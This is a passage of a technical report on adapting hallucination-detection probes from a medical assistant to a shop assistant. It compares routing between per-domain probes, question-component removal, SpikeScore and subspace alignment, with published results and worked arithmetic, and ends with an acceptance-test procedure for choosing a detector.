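A retailer can find hallucinated replies for training faster by labelling the replies that the old detector or a catalogue check marks as suspicious. Replies from a simulated store could also help. The test set still has to represent the replies real customers receive.

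### One detector per domain

The company could train a separate probe for each subject instead of adapting one probe to all of them. A router, which is a classifier that decides which probe should score a reply, is useful when one assistant answers both medical and shop questions, or when the shop needs different detectors for product specifications and order updates. If the medical and shop assistants are separate, no router is needed to choose between their probes.

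Telling the domains apart is usually easy. Dubanowska and colleagues' classifier perfectly recognised prompts with business listings. The difficult cases are questions that belong to both domains, such as whether a blood-pressure monitor in the shop is accurate enough for someone with an irregular heartbeat.

Suppose the shop probe catches 76% of hallucinated shop replies and flags 24% of correct ones, while the medical probe flags 24% of shop replies whether they are right or wrong. If the router sends a random 10% of shop replies to the medical probe, the overall catch rate falls only from 76% to 71%.

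But the router's mistakes won't be random. If it sends every reply about health products to the medical probe, the catch rate is 24% for those replies and still 76% for headphones and jackets. If health products account for a tenth of the hallucinations, the average is still 71%, even though the detector is worst where an error could hurt someone. The company should measure the catch rate separately for replies that the router classifies with low confidence.

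One remedy is to use both probes and weight their results by the router's probability r that the reply belongs to the shop:

p = r · p_shop + (1 − r) · p_medical

If r is 0.6 and the probes give 0.50 (shop) and 0.10 (medical), the combined probability is 0.34. That is above the 25% threshold from the earlier example, so a person would check the reply. If the router had chosen only the medical probe, the reply would have gone unchecked. The formula requires calibrated probabilities from both probes and the router.

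Another option is to flag a reply if either probe flags it. In the same example, if the probes' flags were independent, this would catch 82% of hallucinated shop replies but raise the false alarm rate from 24% to 42%.

A router can choose only among existing probes. When the shop starts selling something quite different, such as travel insurance, the router will send replies about it to a probe that wasn't trained on data of that kind.

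The company should try a single probe trained on both medical and e-commerce labels before it builds a router, since Azizian and colleagues' joint probe did nearly as well as their separate ones.

### Removing the question from the answer

Some methods try to make a detector transfer without any labels from the new domain. Examples are training on many datasets and perturbation normalisation, which compares an answer with altered copies of it. The three methods below need less training data or work on a wider range of answers. The results come from the teams that developed these methods, so the company should treat them as unconfirmed.

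*When Answers Stray from Questions* attributes much of the change between domains to the question. The hidden state at the end of an answer also contains information about the question, which a probe may learn to use. The paper's method removes part of that information before training the probe.

1. At every layer, record the hidden state h_Q at the last token of the question and h_A at the last token of the answer.
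2. Subtract from h_A the part that points along h_Q: v = h_A − (h_A · h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q. What is left is at right angles to h_Q.
3. Give each layer a Fisher score, which is the squared distance between the average v of correct and hallucinated answers, divided by the sum of their variances. Choose 15 layers with high scores, and penalise any layer that is very similar to one already chosen.
4. Within those layers, keep the components with the highest Fisher scores until they account for 90% of the total.
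5. Train a small neural network on the remaining numbers.

Suppose h_Q is (3, 4) and h_A is (5, 5). The part of h_A along h_Q is 35/25 times (3, 4), which is (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting this from h_A leaves (0.8, −0.6).

#### The biomedical test

The researchers trained detectors on a mixture of three general question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions) and tested them on BioASQ. In the table, the first number in each pair is the AUROC after training on BioASQ, and the second is after training only on the general questions. SINdex, which needs no training labels, samples ten answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

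| Model | SAPLMA | Question component removed | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.757 → 0.592 | 0.746 → 0.722 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.792 → 0.568 | 0.775 → 0.756 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 → 0.553 | 0.784 → 0.767 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.832 → 0.636 | 0.800 → 0.775 | 0.814 |

SAPLMA loses 0.21 on average, while the new detector loses 0.02. After the move to BioASQ, the new detector scores 0.13 to 0.21 higher than SAPLMA. Of the three methods' results, this is the most relevant to the company because the subject changed. However, the dataset also changed, and the detector was moved into medicine rather than out of it.

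The table comes from one training run per model. Over five runs on Qwen3-30B, SAPLMA averaged 0.724 and the new detector 0.768, so the new detector's lead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.04. On Qwen3-14B, its lead grows from 0.21 to 0.26. SAPLMA's results had a standard deviation of almost 0.05 between runs, while the new detector's barely changed. The other two models have no repeated transfer runs.

Removing the question component explains only part of the new detector's lead. When the researchers applied the same selection of layers and components to the whole answer state, the AUROC on BioASQ was 0.661 with Qwen3-14B and 0.724 with Qwen3-30B. Both scores close at least half the gap between SAPLMA and the new detector in the table.

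A probe that used only the question's hidden state did surprisingly well, at 0.711 and 0.730. It can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, so it must be detecting which questions the model tends to get wrong. That helps rank questions by difficulty, but a shop needs to know whether a specific reply about a charger is wrong. If compatibility questions are usually difficult, a detector that relies on difficulty would flag many correct replies to them.

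SINdex scored higher than the transferred detector on all four models. But it has to sample ten extra answers, while the transferred detector took 0.0126 seconds per question on Qwen3-14B, about 2% of the time needed to generate an answer. A company that checks only a small share of its replies might prefer SINdex.

#### What the centroid shift measures

To explain the result, the researchers measured how far the hidden states move between domains. They took the distance between the average hidden state for the general questions and the average for BioASQ, and divided it by an average standard deviation:

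centroid shift = ‖μ_source − μ_target‖ / σ̄

At every layer of both Qwen models, the part of the answer state along the question shifted most between domains, the whole answer state shifted less, and the part at right angles to the question shifted least. The part at right angles also contained less information about the domain on a second measure, which compares the hidden states with the domain labels.

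These measurements fit the idea behind the method, but they don't fully explain why the ranking improved. A shift shared by a whole domain doesn't change a linear probe's ranking, though it could affect the small neural network in step 5. A more direct test would check whether the direction from correct to hallucinated answers changes less between domains after the subtraction.

### Scoring changes during a follow-up conversation

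A model that has given a wrong answer may contradict itself when someone keeps asking about it. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a detector called SpikeScore.

1. Train SAPLMA on labelled answers from the source domain.
2. After the model answers a question, send it a series of follow-up prompts and let it reply to each. The prompts challenge the answer mildly at first and more strongly later. Including the original answer, the conversation has 20 turns.
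3. Use SAPLMA to score every turn, giving S₁ to S₂₀.
4. At each turn between the first and the last, compute |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|. This is large when the score jumps up and falls back again, or the reverse.
5. Take the largest of these values, and flag the original answer if it is above a threshold.

If four successive scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, the largest value is |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.2. Scores that rise in equal steps, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, give zero.

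The formula is unaffected by two changes in the scores that can make ordinary probes fail. Adding the same offset to every score has no effect, because the offset appears once in each outer term and is subtracted twice in the middle. Reversing the probe by replacing every S with 1 − S only flips the sign inside the absolute value. SpikeScore could therefore work in a domain where the original probe ranks answers backwards, as long as wrong answers still lead to larger swings in the score.

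It has no such protection against a probe whose scores barely vary. If all shop replies score close to 1, even a clear contradiction may change the score very little.

#### Results on six datasets

Deng and colleagues trained on one dataset at a time and tested on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading in several languages, conversations about a passage, and two kinds of mathematics. The table gives the average AUROC over all these transfers. Perplexity, which needs no labels, measures how low a probability the model assigned to the words in its own answer.

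| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore with SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.611 | 0.630 |
| SpikeScore with perplexity | 0.679 | 0.716 | 0.674 | 0.711 |

SpikeScore turns a probe that barely works on other datasets into a reasonably good one. It also makes perplexity a better detector, so a company without labels could use SpikeScore with perplexity to rank replies, although it would still need some labels to set a threshold.

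ICR Probe does almost as well on two of the four models. It scores the original answer directly, without a follow-up conversation, so it would be the more practical of the two methods for a live shop assistant. These results are also an independent test of ICR Probe, whose developers had reported good transfer between similar question sets.

SpikeScore requires 19 extra replies for every answer, each generated from a longer conversation than the last. Deng and colleagues found that the AUROC levelled off after about 15 to 20 turns, then sometimes fell, because even conversations that began with a correct answer could drift into errors. A customer can't wait for 19 replies, but the company could use the method overnight to audit a sample, or apply it only when a detector that uses less compute gives an inconclusive score.

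The test changed the subject, the task and the form of the answers together, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. No dataset covered medicine or shopping. Deng and colleagues also ran a test closer to the shop's setup, in which they trained the detector on CoQA, a set of conversations about a supplied passage, and tested it on a system that searches a collection of texts before answering. On questions from RAGTruth, SpikeScore got an AUROC of 0.763 to 0.854, compared with 0.587 to 0.634 for SAPLMA.

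They also derive a guarantee that a hallucinated answer will score above a correct one at least 77.5% of the time. It depends on averages and standard deviations that they measured with Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of five test datasets. When they averaged the AUROC over the separate datasets, the result was below 0.775 for three of the six training sets. A guarantee for a mixture doesn't have to hold for each dataset in it, and this one doesn't cover a domain where nobody has taken those measurements.

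Deng and colleagues presented the method at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The conference's reviewers will have assessed the paper, but other researchers may not have repeated the experiments.

### Aligning the main directions of two domains

Subspace alignment changes the hidden states before they reach the detector. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *TruthPrInt*, used it to detect objects that vision-language models, which describe images in words, had invented. It needs unlabelled hidden states from the new domain. (They call the training domain the "target" and the test domain the "source", the reverse of the usage here.)

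1. In each domain, subtract the average hidden state from every hidden state, and scale the results to length 1.
2. Find the 64 directions in which each domain's hidden states vary most. Put them in the columns of two matrices, B_s for the source and B_t for the target.
3. Compute M = B_tᵀB_s, which contains the cosine between every target direction and every source direction.
4. Represent each source hidden state h by the 64 numbers hᵀB_s, and each target hidden state by the 64 numbers hᵀB_tM.
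5. Train the detector on the source numbers and apply it to the target numbers.

Subtracting the averages removes a shift that affects the whole domain. The remaining steps discard any part of a target hidden state outside the target domain's 64 main directions. The discarded part may contain noise that would cause errors in the source probe's predictions.

Alignment does not turn the separating direction. For a linear probe with weights w in the original space, the target score is hᵀB_tB_tᵀw, which is the score the old probe would give after deleting the part of h outside the target's main directions. If the probe ranks shop replies in reverse because of a feature that varies strongly among them, alignment keeps that feature and the ranking stays reversed.

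The 64 directions also may not contain everything the detector needs. Duan and colleagues assume that the directions with the most variance preserve the information about hallucination. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on TruthfulQA, a probe using the five directions with the most variance scored 0.795, while one using five directions chosen with labels scored 0.926. Probes using 100 high-variance directions averaged 0.929 over the three datasets, so 64 may be enough, but the company would have to check.

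Subtracting each domain's average score also causes errors when the hallucination rate differs between domains. In the earlier illustration, hallucinated answers score 1.4 higher than correct ones on average. If 30% of medical answers are hallucinated, the overall medical average is 0.42 above the average for correct answers. If 5% of shop answers are hallucinated, the difference is only 0.07. The subtraction therefore leaves shop scores 0.35 too high, and the medical threshold would flag 36% of correct shop replies instead of 24%.

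#### A change of model and images

Duan and colleagues trained a detector on MiniGPT-4's descriptions of one image collection and tested it on other models' descriptions of images from another. The detector transferred poorly without alignment, but alignment made it much better at finding invented objects, with few false alarms. Both collections contained general photographs, so the subject matter hardly changed.

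They then used the detector to revise descriptions as the models wrote them. With LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions that mentioned an invented object fell from 19.6% to 10.3%. The drop is encouraging for transfer between models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, because the system also went back and chose different words whenever the detector flagged an object.

The published formula in step 3 also works only if both models' hidden states have the same length. Duan and colleagues report a successful transfer between models whose hidden states differ in length, but don't explain how they computed M for it. A company that wants to use alignment when switching to a model with a different hidden-state length would need to work out that calculation first.

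Once the company has the two sets of directions, alignment requires only a small matrix multiplication for each reply. It makes most sense when labels from a few shop replies suggest that the probe's ranking is weakened but not reversed.

### An acceptance test for the shop assistant

Whichever method the company chooses, it should test the detector on real shop replies before relying on it. The test should include the old probe with a new threshold, the adapted detector and a text-only baseline like the one for the matched datasets. If 500 or more shop labels are available for training, the test should also include a new probe trained only on those labels.

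1. Write down the pass mark before anyone has seen a score.
2. Draw a random sample of real replies, and label them by the same rule as the matched datasets.
3. Divide the replies into a fitting part and a test part, keeping all replies about a product in the same part.
4. Use only the fitting part to train detectors, choose layers and set thresholds. Extra labelled replies that aren't random can go here too.
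5. Run each finished detector once on the test part, and compare them on exactly the same replies.

#### Setting the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how many flagged replies the company can check. Suppose its staff can check 10% of replies and it wants to catch at least half of the hallucinations. If 5% of replies are hallucinated, a detector that just meets this target will flag 100 of every 1,000 replies, 25 of them hallucinated and 75 correct. With normally distributed scores like those in the earlier illustration, meeting the target requires an AUROC of about 0.84.

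A catch rate of exactly 50% on the test isn't enough, because the result may be due to luck. The company could require the lower end of the 95% interval for the catch rate to be at least 50%. The table shows how this requirement applies to test sets of different sizes.

| Random replies in the test part | Hallucinated replies, at 5% | Catches needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 32 (64%) |
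| 3,000 | 150 | 88 (59%) |

The larger test is expensive, but it is less likely to reject a detector that really catches 60%. A company that can afford only the smaller test should expect to reject a useful detector sometimes.

The adapted detector should also beat the text-only baseline by a margin chosen in advance, such as 0.05 in AUROC. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the company can resample the products in the test set many times and recompute both AUROCs each time. The range of the differences is more informative than a separate interval for each AUROC, because both detectors may make errors on the same replies.

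#### Acting on the result

| Result on the test part | Decision |
|---|---|
| The old probe passes with its new threshold | keep it, unless the adapted detector is clearly better |
| Only the adapted detector passes | use the adapted detector |
| The text-only baseline passes and does about as well as the adapted detector | use the baseline, which doesn't need hidden states |
| A new probe trained on shop labels beats the adapted one | drop the medical training data |
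| Nothing passes | check claims against the catalogue, and send risky replies to staff |

The company shouldn't keep adjusting a detector and retesting it on the same test set until it passes. With 150 hallucinated replies, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. If the company tried 20 equally good detectors with independent errors, the highest measured AUROC would be about 0.04 too high. After a failed test, the company needs a new sample.

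Passing the test on the whole sample also doesn't show that the detector catches the most harmful errors. A detector could meet the target by catching wrong battery-life figures while missing every false claim that a charger is safe for a particular device. The company should set a separate minimum for such claims and collect extra examples of them for the test, since a random sample may contain few. It should also repeat the test after changing the language model or the prompt layout, because either change can shift the hidden states even when the products and customers stay the same.
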